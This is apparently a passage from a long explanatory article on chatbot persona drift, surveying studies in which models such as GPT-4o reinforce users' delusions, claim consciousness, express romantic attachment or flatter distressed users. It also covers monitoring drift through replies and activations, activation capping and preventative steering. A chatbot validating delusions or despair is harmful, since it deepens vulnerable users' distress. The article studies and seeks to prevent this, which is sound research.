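Mehta and colleagues analysed chat logs from real users. Their statistical model fitted the logs significantly better when it allowed chatbots to influence users as well as users to influence chatbots. The chatbots' influence on themselves also tended to stay high once it had built up, and its level at one message was detectably linked to its level up to 17 chatbot messages later. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier endorsements had raised the odds of another endorsement more than sevenfold.

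This influence builds up more when the messages are closer together. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion on every turn, the half-life that Mehta's team estimated implies that the combined influence of its messages would level off at about four times that of a single message. If it did so only every fifth turn, the combined influence would peak at about 1.3 times that of a single message. A long conversation that often turns to other subjects should therefore build up much less influence than a shorter one that stays on the delusion.

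### The same history, different models

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models the same conversation history to compare how different chatbots would respond to the same user, which the logs can't show. The history came from a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 in which one of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user. During it, Lee became convinced that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious.

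The team then sent the models twelve test messages with no history, the first 50 turns or all 116. In the history, the chatbot's earlier lines appeared as the model's own. In one test message, Lee wanted to stop taking psychiatric medication. People rated each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and on four safe ones, such as challenging it or referring Lee to outside help.

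| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less safety |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | More safety, slightly less risk |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. The model denied being conscious when asked without any history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when given the full history. The test messages stayed the same, so the earlier conversation must have caused the change. There was no system prompt, so the change can't be due to instructions losing their influence over time.

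The same history made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 respond more safely. They seem to have used it as evidence that Lee was unwell. Most models in Sterna's study similarly moved toward a clinical view as the delusion grew. The safer models often used the relationship in the transcript too, taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that Lee wouldn't feel betrayed by the change.

Accepting a user's beliefs was also separate from sounding warm. GPT-4o was the least warm of the five models, so the two safest were both warmer. This gives the job-seeker reason to hope that a chatbot can stay kind for a hundred turns without agreeing that the search is hopeless.

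The experiment has some limits. The team generated only one reply for each combination of model, message and history, although repeated replies in two cases were largely consistent. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history came before it. The history was written with GPT-5, and a conversation with another model might never have gone that far.

### Length or content?

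Nicholls and colleagues show that a model's replies can depend heavily on the earlier conversation, but they don't separate the effect of its length from that of its content. Lee's beliefs were much more extreme after 116 turns than after 50. A useful control would be 116 turns about a neutral topic such as gardening, followed by the same test messages.

The content of even a very short conversation can have a large effect on a model. *Please Reach Out* (2026) found that a single earlier exchange could significantly change how often models referred users with mental health symptoms to professional help, though the models still responded to how severe the symptoms were. Developers therefore can't assume that a chatbot is safe from this kind of influence just because a conversation is short.

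*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares delusional conversations with matched ones that contain distress but no delusion. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B identified the danger when a distressed user described harming themselves, but treated the same behaviour as meaningful when the user gave it a delusional explanation. The distress and behaviour were matched, so the difference came from the user's framing.

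Longer conversations without much emotional content didn't make models more frustrated in *Gemma Needs Help*, but some models in *ContextEcho* changed their tone during long coding sessions.

Longer conversations also contain more of the chatbot's own replies, which could keep a mood or belief going. *DelusionEval* (2026) varies how many earlier messages a model reads and uses a regression to separate the effects of conversation length from those of how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way.

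Length by itself seems most likely to matter when a chatbot's persona depends on a system prompt, because any new text from the user can dilute the instructions. For the default persona, the evidence suggests that the content of the turns matters more. Fifty turns of editing cover letters would probably move the job-seeker's chatbot less than ten turns in which both sides keep agreeing that there is no hope. But fifty turns of that agreement would give the user far more time to become convinced than ten would, even if the chatbot had stopped drifting long before.

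## How can drift be detected during a conversation?

If a chatbot is starting to share a job-seeker's despair, its developer would want to know before the despair appears in a reply. A monitor can look for this drift in the chatbot's replies or in the network's activations. Anyone with the replies can analyse them. Reading activations requires access to the network, but it can give a warning before the model has written anything.

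### Asking the same questions again

Researchers can detect drift by asking a model the same questions at intervals and comparing its answers. Luo and Laban (2026) tried this in *SPASM* with language models playing clients who wanted help with emotional, legal or financial problems. Before each conversation, the client answered questions about its values, motivation and how it copes with stress. At set turns, the researchers asked the same questions to a separate copy of the model that had read the conversation so far. The questions never entered the real conversation, so they couldn't influence it.

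The researchers then converted the answers into embeddings and calculated

drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, E converts an answer into its embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity. The score is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way and rises as they diverge, up to a maximum of 2. Here is an invented example, with embeddings of only two numbers:

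| When asked | Answer about coping with stress | Embedding | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | "I make a plan." | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Turn 5 | "I take a break, then make a plan." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 |
| Turn 15, after a sad conversation | "There's no point in planning." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 |
| Turn 15, after an elated conversation | "Everything always works out!" | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.40 |

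The last two answers are opposites but get the same score, because the formula, like the Assistant Axis, measures how far an answer has moved but not in which direction. Another limitation is that Luo and Laban questioned the simulated client, not the chatbot helping it. Questioning a chatbot might bring back the Assistant persona and hide the drift.

### Scoring replies in real conversations

*DelusionEval* looks for specific behaviours in a model's ordinary replies. It uses the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, mainly GPT-4o. These logs seem to overlap heavily with those Mehta's team analysed, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long, in which the chatbot had shown a behaviour they wanted to test.

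The tested model reads one of these stretches up to a user message and writes a reply. For the next message, it reads the original chat again, without its own reply, so every model responds to the same conversation. GPT-5.1 then scores each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour being measured, and a cutoff turns the score into a yes or no. The 16 behaviours fall into five categories: sycophancy, delusion, relationships (such as expressing romantic feelings), facilitating harm and discouraging harm.

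The table shows how often replies contained three kinds of harmful behaviour.

| Replies from | Delusion | Relationships | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original chats | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

All the tested models did better than the original chats in these categories, but this comparison favors them because the researchers chose stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did far better when rerun. This may also be because the original chats had system prompts or memories that the test lacked. The GPT-4o rerun is therefore a fairer baseline. Compared with it, GPT-5.4 did much better, while Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1 percent for delusion) did worse.

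Newer models weren't always better, and more reasoning made little difference. But the reasoning text can be useful to a monitor. In its reasoning, Qwen3.5 often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but was "alive" within the narrative.

The researchers also tested whether a longer history changes the reply to the same message. With 350 more of the earlier messages in the context, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. In a regression that controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour, each additional 100 messages raised relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. So a long history can affect replies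 beyond the chatbot's tendency to repeat itself, at least when the user is already in a delusional spiral.

### Simulated users and the real product

The user's messages in *DelusionEval* are fixed, so it can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the user down. A simulated user can respond to what the model writes. In Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, one language model plays the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades every reply on nine behaviours, such as pushback, escalation and delusion reinforcement. The 30 opening prompts cover subjects from mania to AI consciousness. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark and builds on it.

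*CoMPASS* (2026) similarly has a language model try to form a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot, and scores how far the chatbot accepts or resists at each turn. The conversations can last up to 12 turns, but most ended earlier. This makes later scores harder to interpret, because a rising average could mean that chatbots became more accepting or that conversations with resistant chatbots had already ended.

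Simulated users also make it harder to tell which side changed, because a model's scores may worsen only after the user has become more extreme. Replaying a fixed conversation avoids this problem, but the tested model must continue from replies written by another model.

Both methods usually reach the model through its API, the interface other software uses to send it text. Kirgis's team checked whether the API gives the same results as the ChatGPT website. They ran 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening prompts on GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both places, for a total of 56 conversations. On the website, research assistants copied each message across by hand. OpenAI describes the API versions as suitable for testing the models people use in ChatGPT.

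Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour as on the website and referred the user to outside help only a fortieth as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference and behaved somewhat worse on the website. Developers therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that the website is always safer. The website may add a hidden system prompt or moderation filters, but the cause can't be determined from the experiment.

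The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, shortly after its release, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour on these prompts. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed, though the model's name was the same. GPT-4o hardly changed. With only 14 conversations per condition, small differences could be due to chance, but a reversal this large suggests that OpenAI had changed the model or how it ran.

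An average over the whole conversation can also hide a difference that matters to the user. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, as a user who is getting worse would need.

### Why one drift score isn't enough

A single drift score for a conversation can depend heavily on how drift is measured, partly because models' descriptions of themselves often don't match their behaviour. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models a persona and tested them three times during an 18-turn neutral conversation. The models' self-reports stayed stable, but other language models' ratings of the text showed the persona fading.

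*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) measured how 100 personas changed after life events, using a personality questionnaire for traits and decisions in short scenarios for behaviour. Across eight models, the correlation between changes in traits and changes in behaviour was only 0.003 to 0.105. When both changed, they moved in the same direction 48 to 63 percent of the time, not much better than chance.

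The gap between how a model describes itself and how it behaves can be especially large for emotion. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), questionnaire scores differed from behaviour by an average of 22.7 percentage points, and by 47.5 points for acting rashly when upset. Models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in concrete situations. A monitor that only asks a chatbot how it feels could therefore raise a false alarm.

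LLM judges add another source of error. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compared a judge's yes-or-no ratings with those of five people. The judge's agreement with the most common human rating was 0.93 where all five people agreed, but 0.76 where only two did. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the material. People probably often disagree about whether a reply is sympathetic or despairing. In Kirgis's study, two trained research assistants' ratings of individual behaviours correlated at just 0.41, although the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

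Whether a detector works can depend on how its criteria are worded. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector that compares text with short descriptions of good and bad behaviour by AI agents. When the descriptions were general maxims, its AUC was 0.51. (The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen case of drift above a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing.) After its developers rewrote the maxims as first-person sentences about concrete actions, the AUC rose to 0.79.

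When a problem is rare, many of a detector's alarms are false. Luo and Laban used an LLM judge to find echoing, in which one agent drops its role and adopts its partner's. In a sample where echoing was common, 97 percent of the judge's alarms were correct, and it caught 86 percent of the cases. The researchers then changed the transcript each model read so that every line was labelled as the model's own or its partner's. People found no echoing in the new conversations, but the judge still flagged about 11 percent of them on average.

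Suppose a monitor with those error rates checks 1,000 conversations, 10 of which contain real drift. It would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 109 normal conversations, so only one alarm in 13 or 14 would be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer look, but not if it interrupts the user with a warning.

### Reading activations before the reply

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits in a network's activations. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their method. For each trait, the model answers the same 20 questions under system prompts that encourage the trait and under others that encourage its opposite. An LLM judge removes answers that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt asked for. The persona vector is the average activation over the remaining answers with the trait, minus the average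 over those with its opposite.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* uses this method to monitor Llama 3.1 8B for six traits, including empathy, sycophancy and romantic behaviour. It takes each reading at the last token before the reply, using the formula

score = (a · v) / |v|²

where a is the activation, v is the persona vector and |v| is its length. Suppose despairing answers had an average activation of (4, 5) and steady ones (1, 1). The vector for despair is then (3, 4), and |v|² is 9 + 16 = 25. If the activation before a reply is (5, 5), the score is (15 + 20) ÷ 25 = 1.4. An increase of 1 in this score is as large as the average difference between steady and despairing answers.

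To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude write system prompts that requested each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores predicted the requested level with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits. This shows that the vectors can detect an instruction, but it doesn't show that they can predict how a model will behave after twenty emotional messages. The three people who checked the levels rated the system prompts, not the replies.

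The readings also changed in response to single user messages, but by different amounts. For a chatbot with an ordinary assistant prompt, a message designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1. One designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the model did not become much more sycophantic or the vector failed to detect the change, and we can't determine which from the scores alone.

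In a study with 246 participants, people who saw the scores update during a chat rated the chatbot's traits more accurately than those who saw a single reading at the start. Accuracy was measured by how closely their ratings matched the scores themselves. The display helped people understand what the monitor was measuring, but it would have misled them if the monitor were wrong.

A single reading before the reply can also miss changes that occur while the model is writing. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) takes a reading at every token of a model's reasoning and records the readings' average, variation and final value. In a chat, these measurements could distinguish a reply that is gloomy throughout from one that acknowledges the user's gloom and then moves on.

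Activations can also show which way a model is drifting. In *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, simulated users with contrasting personalities, such as ironic and diplomatic, talked to Gemma 2 27B in 2,940 conversations. Gemma's activations moved toward the user's style even though it had no instruction to match it. The average difference between contrasting groups was 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations, so the groups hardly overlapped. With neutral users, the type of topic alone explained 53 to 64 percent of the variation, so a monitor that ignores the topic could mistake a change of subject for drift. The study is about personality, though, not distress.

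### Changing directions and fitting sympathy

A persona vector could stop working during the conversations it is meant to monitor. In Gemma 3, the direction that separated true from false answers reversed during a conversation about chakras, and a direction for despair might change too. A developer could check for this by copying the conversation at a given point and scoring two alternative replies, one clearly despairing and one steady. If the despairing reply no longer scores higher, the vector's scores aren't reliable at that point.

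Text-based monitors have a similar weakness. A judge that reads the whole conversation is also a language model with a long, one-sided context, so it could start rating the chatbot's view as reasonable even though its criteria haven't changed. A judge that reads only the latest reply is less easily swayed, but it can't determine what a reply like "you're right" is agreeing with. A developer could run the judge both ways and have a person review the cases where the results differ.

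A monitor also has to distinguish sympathy from shared despair, which simple emotion classifiers can't do. A judge can do better if it is asked separately whether the reply recognises the user's feeling, whether it expresses that feeling as the chatbot's own, and whether it accepts the user's conclusion. A monitor that reads activations should use Sofroniew's present-speaker directions during the reply.

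### A measurement over three turns

To show that drift toward a user is building up, a monitor would need to record the turn number, the user's emotion, the reply's emotion and a baseline. To get the baseline, the developer sends the user's latest message to the same model in a fresh chat and scores the emotion in that reply. The difference between the two replies' scores estimates how much the earlier conversation has changed the model's response. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* measures influence between models in a similar way. It scores a model for a trait such as flattery when the model talks to a partner, then subtracts the model's score when talking to a copy of itself.

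Here is how this might work for the job-seeker, with invented scores from −10 (despair) to +10 (elation):

| Turn | User's message | User | Reply | Fresh reply | Reply minus fresh reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "nine applications. no replies." | −4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | "nobody will ever hire me again" | −8 | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | "wait. i have an interview on tuesday" | +4 | −2 | +4 | −6 |

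At turn 1, the chatbot's reply is slightly sad, but no sadder than its reply to the same message in a fresh chat, so this is ordinary sympathy. At turn 2, its reply is 5 points gloomier than at turn 1. The fresh-chat reply also gets 2 points gloomier, because the second message calls for more sympathy. The other 3 points come from the earlier conversation.

At turn 3, the fresh reply is "That's great news! Shall we prepare?", while the chatbot in the long conversation writes, "don't get your hopes up." The chatbot's mood score has risen from −6 to −2, so a monitor that tracked only its replies would report a recovery. A monitor that tracked only the distance between user and chatbot would report an increase from 2 points to 6. Comparing the chatbot's reply with the fresh one shows that the earlier conversation now has twice the effect it had at turn 2, and that the chatbot's tone still reflects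 the user's earlier mood.

Since a model's replies vary at random, a developer should average the scores of several fresh replies before treating a difference of 3 points as real. A message such as "same again today" also makes little sense alone, so the fresh chat may need a short, neutral summary of the facts. A real difference isn't always a fault, since a long history can justify a more worried reply.

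Comparing replies with the baseline can also miss a problem. If the model would agree even in a fresh chat that nobody will hire the job-seeker, the difference is zero, so the developer needs to check the claims in each reply as well.

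## Can drift be stopped inside the network?

A monitor can alert a developer that a chatbot is drifting from its Assistant persona, but it doesn't correct the drift. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which limits how far the model's activations can move from the Assistant end of the axis and corrects them while the model is running.

### How activation capping works

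The rule for correcting an activation is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer for one token, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces it. The vector v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to length 1. The projection of h onto v is ⟨h, v⟩, and τ (tau) is the lowest projection allowed. The function min returns the smaller of two numbers, so it is negative if the projection is below τ and 0 otherwise.

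Suppose τ is 2.0. If the projection is 1.2, the min term is −0.8, and subtracting −0.8 times v adds 0.8 along the axis, which raises the projection to 2.0. If the projection is 2.5, the min term is the smaller of 0.5 and 0, which is 0, so the activation doesn't change.

Ordinary steering adds the same amount every time, whether or not the activation needs it:

| Projection before | With a floor of 2.0 | With 0.8 added every time |
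|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Adding the same amount to every activation corrects the first one too little and changes the last one unnecessarily. Anthropic says it uses capping to avoid the second problem, because constantly pushing a model toward the Assistant could make it less capable.

The rule changes only the part of an activation that lies along the axis. In the two-number network used earlier, the despairing friend was at (1, 4) and the serene mystic at (1, −3). A floor of 2 would move them to (2, 4) and (2, −3), so the second number, which distinguishes despair from serenity, would stay the same. The later layers might still produce a less despairing reply, since they use both numbers. But the agreeable professional, who accepts that nobody will hire the job-seeker while still sounding like an assistant, might never fall below the floor.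 Capping can therefore reduce drift toward the user only when that drift also moves the model away from its default persona.

### Where to put the floor

To choose τ, Lu's team used 912,000 replies in which the models either behaved normally or took on another character. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harmful replies and preserving the models' abilities, and was roughly the average projection of a default reply.

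Lu and colleagues seem to have counted percentiles from the Assistant end, so a floor at the 25th percentile would have about three quarters of the answers below it, not one quarter. This would explain why they describe the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th. It would also fit with the default persona's average, which should be higher than most of the answers because most were in character and the default persona is near the Assistant end.

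If the floor is near the average default reply, capping will also adjust many ordinary replies, though usually only slightly. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged.

The team had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. This may be because each layer adds to the activation, so later layers could undo a correction made at a single layer. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping along the main line of variation between the roles, which is similar to the Assistant Axis, reduced harmful replies less than capping along the Assistant Axis itself.

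A floor calibrated in English wouldn't suit other languages. Qwen's default replies in the 30 other languages that Yoo and colleagues tested fall below the English floor, so capping would change even a calm conversation about train times, with the largest changes in languages that have little text on the web. A developer would need a separate floor for each language, and perhaps a separate axis.

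### What the 60 percent measures

Lu and colleagues report that capping with these settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent, while Anthropic's summary gives a figure of roughly 50 percent. The test used the 1,100 prompts described earlier, which give the model a harmful character to play. None of them was an emotional conversation, and the harmful character was there from the start, so the figure doesn't measure drift.

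The 60 percent reduction is also relative. If a model gave harmful answers to 80 percent of these prompts without capping, it would still give them to 32 percent with capping.

To check whether capping made the models worse at other things, the team used four standard tests:

| Test | Ability | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
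| GSM8k | School maths | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. They report no loss of performance at the chosen settings, and some settings slightly improved a few scores.

This is encouraging, but the evidence has weaknesses. The team chose the settings by adding up the changes on all four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also seem to have chosen the settings using the same prompts and tests they report results on, which tends to make the results look a bit better than they would on new ones. And a good score on 171 problems doesn't show that a capped model can comfort someone in a long conversation.

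### Replaying the emotional conversations

For emotional conversations, the evidence is a few case studies. Lu's team reran conversations in which a model had gone wrong, adding capping but keeping the user messages the same.

When capped, Qwen still gave emotional support to the isolated user it had originally told "I will be with you forever", but it also pointed them toward people in their life. Capped Llama did much the same with the user who was growing attached to it, and it treated their suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. In the conversation about AI consciousness, capped Qwen gave measured answers about whether it might be aware and no longer encouraged the user's theories. Lu and colleagues claim only that the original replies were clearly inappropriate, not that the capped ones were the best possible.

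The replies seem to have become safer without becoming distant, which is what one would want for the job-seeker. But the user's messages were fixed, so the replays don't test a live interaction. In the original conversation, the isolated user said they would never talk to anyone else again after the chatbot had supported their withdrawal. In the replay, they say the same thing even though the chatbot has just suggested seeing other people. A real user might have taken the suggestion, argued with it or switched to another chatbot.

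The test may therefore be too hard or too easy. The scripted user gets worse no matter how good the capped replies are, while a live user might have recovered. But a live user who felt rebuffed could also have pushed back in ways the script doesn't include. Lu's team found that reusing the messages didn't badly disrupt the conversations, but that only shows the transcripts still made sense.

The replays also don't show whether capping kept the later replies safe directly or mostly by making the earlier ones safer. The floor was active at every token, so the model wrote safer early replies and then continued from those. An experimenter could separate the two effects by leaving the first ten turns uncapped and switching the floor on at the eleventh. That would also show whether capping can correct a conversation that has already gone wrong, which a developer would need to do if a monitor raised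 an alarm halfway through.

### Steering during live conversations

The closest thing to a live test steers the model along a different direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that made it dismissive, then steered it toward compassion. A second copy of the model played an emotionally distressed person looking for support, and could respond to what the steered model wrote. The study included 40 conversations of 10 turns each.

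They compared constant addition with two methods that act only when a projection falls below a threshold. The first raises the projection to a fixed target above the threshold, and the second reflects it across the threshold. With a threshold of 2.0 and a target of 3.0, the first method would raise a projection of 1.2 to 3.0, and the second would raise it to 2.8. Capping would raise it only to 2.0.

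All three methods restored compassion, but with constant addition, the replies became less coherent over the 10 turns and repeated earlier sentences more. The threshold methods kept the replies coherent and caused less repetition, which supports correcting activations only when necessary.

A threshold can still be in the wrong place. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama toward honesty, the activations for ordinary text with nothing dishonest in it often fell near or below the threshold. Moving them to the target made the model less capable.

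The compassion experiment didn't involve drift, because the system prompt made the model dismissive from the first turn. Herbster's team also scored compassion and coherence, not whether the model agreed with the user's beliefs. This omission matters because steering Claude toward "loving" made it more willing to humour a delusion in Sofroniew's experiments. A compassionate reply could still agree with a user who says "nobody will ever hire me again".

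The repetition may get worse in longer conversations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested several methods of keeping Qwen3-8B expressing a given concept over 20 turns, which is simpler than maintaining a persona. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36 to 10 percent with constant addition, as the model got stuck in loops, and from 91 to 71 percent with an instruction in the system prompt.

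Adding the same push to every token's activations can have a cumulative effect, because later tokens draw on earlier ones that were already pushed. Activation capping, which sets a floor instead, should be less prone to this because it adds nothing once the projection is high enough. But nobody seems to have tested it over hundreds of live turns.

### Preventative steering during training

Capping has to run every time a model writes a reply. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also proposed using their persona vectors during training, so that the finished model needs no correction.

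Their method, preventative steering, adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on useful conversations that contain a lot of flattery. Training would normally adjust the weights until the model flatters users too. If the developer adds the sycophancy vector during training, the vector already makes the model flatter people, so the weights need to change less to produce the same result. The developer then removes the vector, and the finished model should be less sycophantic than it would otherwise have become.

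*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports that the method helped with a related problem. Teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about recent events also made the model more likely to make things up. The researchers compared preventative steering with ordinary steering after training, using enough of each to bring the rate of made-up answers back to its original level.

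| Training | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| None | about 6% |
| Ordinary training | 93% |
| Ordinary training, then steering during use | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering also preserved the model's general knowledge, while steering during use damaged it. When the researchers trained the model on ordinary medical data, which doesn't encourage flattery, preventative steering reduced its sycophancy score to about zero.

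A later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), found weaker effects. Tang's team trained three models on data that made them sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, with trait scores of 89 to 100 percent. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy was still 28 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 60 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 76 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. The team steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain much of the difference.

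The audit also found that steering changed how models respond to harmful requests. Steering against invented facts reduced Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with such requests on one safety test from 72 to 4 percent, although the model still invented facts 77 percent of the time. Steering against sycophancy had the opposite effect on Llama, raising its compliance on the same test from 8 to 12 percent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller change could be noise.

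Neither study followed a model through a long conversation, so they don't show whether preventative steering reduces drift. The method changes the weights before a conversation begins, but drift happens during the conversation, when the weights are fixed. In the equation from Bigelow and colleagues, preventative steering would probably lower b, the model's starting tendency to adopt a persona. It might then take more despairing messages from the job-seeker to make the chatbot drift. But training could leave the effect of each message unchanged, in which case enough messages would still cause drift.

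### What a floor might suppress

Keeping a model near its default persona could make it worse at things users want, such as creative writing. In Lu's conversations, requests for a particular creative voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, and a floor would limit that movement whether the user wanted a poem or reassurance about a delusion. When Lu and colleagues steered the base version of Llama toward the Assistant, it described itself less often with words such as "creative", "curious" and "open-minded". None of the four capability tests measures creative writing, so they could easily have missed such a loss.

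A capped model can still role-play. In the replay of the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still played the information broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. A capped model may therefore be able to write a villain's lines while declining to act like one, but one conversation isn't enough to judge how well it would write them.

There is less evidence that a floor would suppress closeness. Therapist-like characters fall toward the Assistant end in the base models, and the capped replies in the case studies were still supportive. But some users of companion apps want a friend or romantic partner, and such a character may fall below the floor even when nothing is wrong. The developer could lower the floor for those users, though that would weaken the protection for people like the isolated user in the case study, who was drawn in by that kind of companion.

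The axis may also change meaning as a conversation grows. In Lampinen's experiments, the same steering could have opposite effects after different conversations. Capping still improved the later replies in the replays, which is some reason for optimism, but Lu's team calibrated the floor on answers to isolated questions.

### From demonstration to product

Usually only the developer of a proprietary model could add a floor, not a company that builds a companion app on it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves could also add one.

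People can try the method in Anthropic's public demonstration on Neuronpedia, which shows the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B next to a capped version and includes ready-made conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud. Other researchers have begun to borrow the technique. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies upper and lower limits to a model's activations while it reasons, to stop it from gaming how its work is scored.

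No developer appears to have announced using activation capping in a public chatbot. Lu and colleagues say that making it fit for a product is an open challenge.

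## Can prompts or training keep a model steady without making it cold?

A company that can't cap a model's activations can still change the model's instructions, and the model's developer can change its training. Both approaches can make a chatbot less likely to agree that nobody will ever hire the job-seeker, but some versions also make it worse at responding to the job-seeker's distress.

### Reminding a model of its character

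*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the students hardly seemed to have ADHD.

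The researchers tried three kinds of reminder, which the model saw only while writing its next reply. The first repeated the full description of the character, and the second was a two-sentence instruction to remember the character. The third was written by a separate model, which compared the latest ratings with the first ones and gave an instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong.

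| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full description | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Specific instruction | 87% | 18.9 |

The specific instruction worked best, but its lead is probably inflated because the model that wrote it had access to the scores on the same 18 items that the researchers used to measure success.

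The researchers also compared reminders sent at fixed points with reminders sent only after the model's score had moved by about 4.3 points. Waiting for drift gave no consistent advantage, so a monitor may be more useful for deciding what to put in a reminder than when to send it.

For the job-seeker's chatbot, a specific reminder might read, "You agreed that nobody will hire the user. Acknowledge their discouragement, but don't predict failure without evidence." A general reminder to be supportive could make things worse, since agreeing may seem supportive. The study can't settle this because its models were trying to hold an unusual role, while the job-seeker's chatbot needs to stay close to its default persona.

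*ContextEcho* tested a reminder of the default persona. The researchers copied the context of a real coding session at 12 points and, after each copy, asked the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. They asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. An LLM judge scored how closely each answer resembled the usual assistant style, from 0 to 3. After the coding session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler.

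Coding tools often replace the earlier part of a long session with a summary. This had little effect on average drift, which changed by only 0.03 points across 169 such summaries in 57 sessions.

A single reminder of about 78 tokens worked much better, raising nearly all the models close to the top score. It said the model had no aesthetic preferences and no "relational opinions about the user", and showed how to answer a request with one bare command. However, the reminder may have reset the general style of the answers rather than specifically corrected drift. On other formatting tasks, a reminder with the same structure but nothing about the persona worked just as well.

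This reminder could be a poor fit for emotional conversations. The judge gave full marks to answers that disclaimed any preference and none to an answer that chose Python. Such a disclaimer makes little difference to a programmer, but a grieving user may feel dismissed if the chatbot says it has no opinions about them. A reminder for these conversations would need to describe how to be warm as well as what to avoid. Emotional conversations may also lack the practical tasks that the model keeps returning to in a coding session.

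The size of the drift is also uncertain. Across the 57 sessions, five LLM judges gave conflicting results on whether the average model had moved away from the assistant style at all.

### Recognising distress isn't enough

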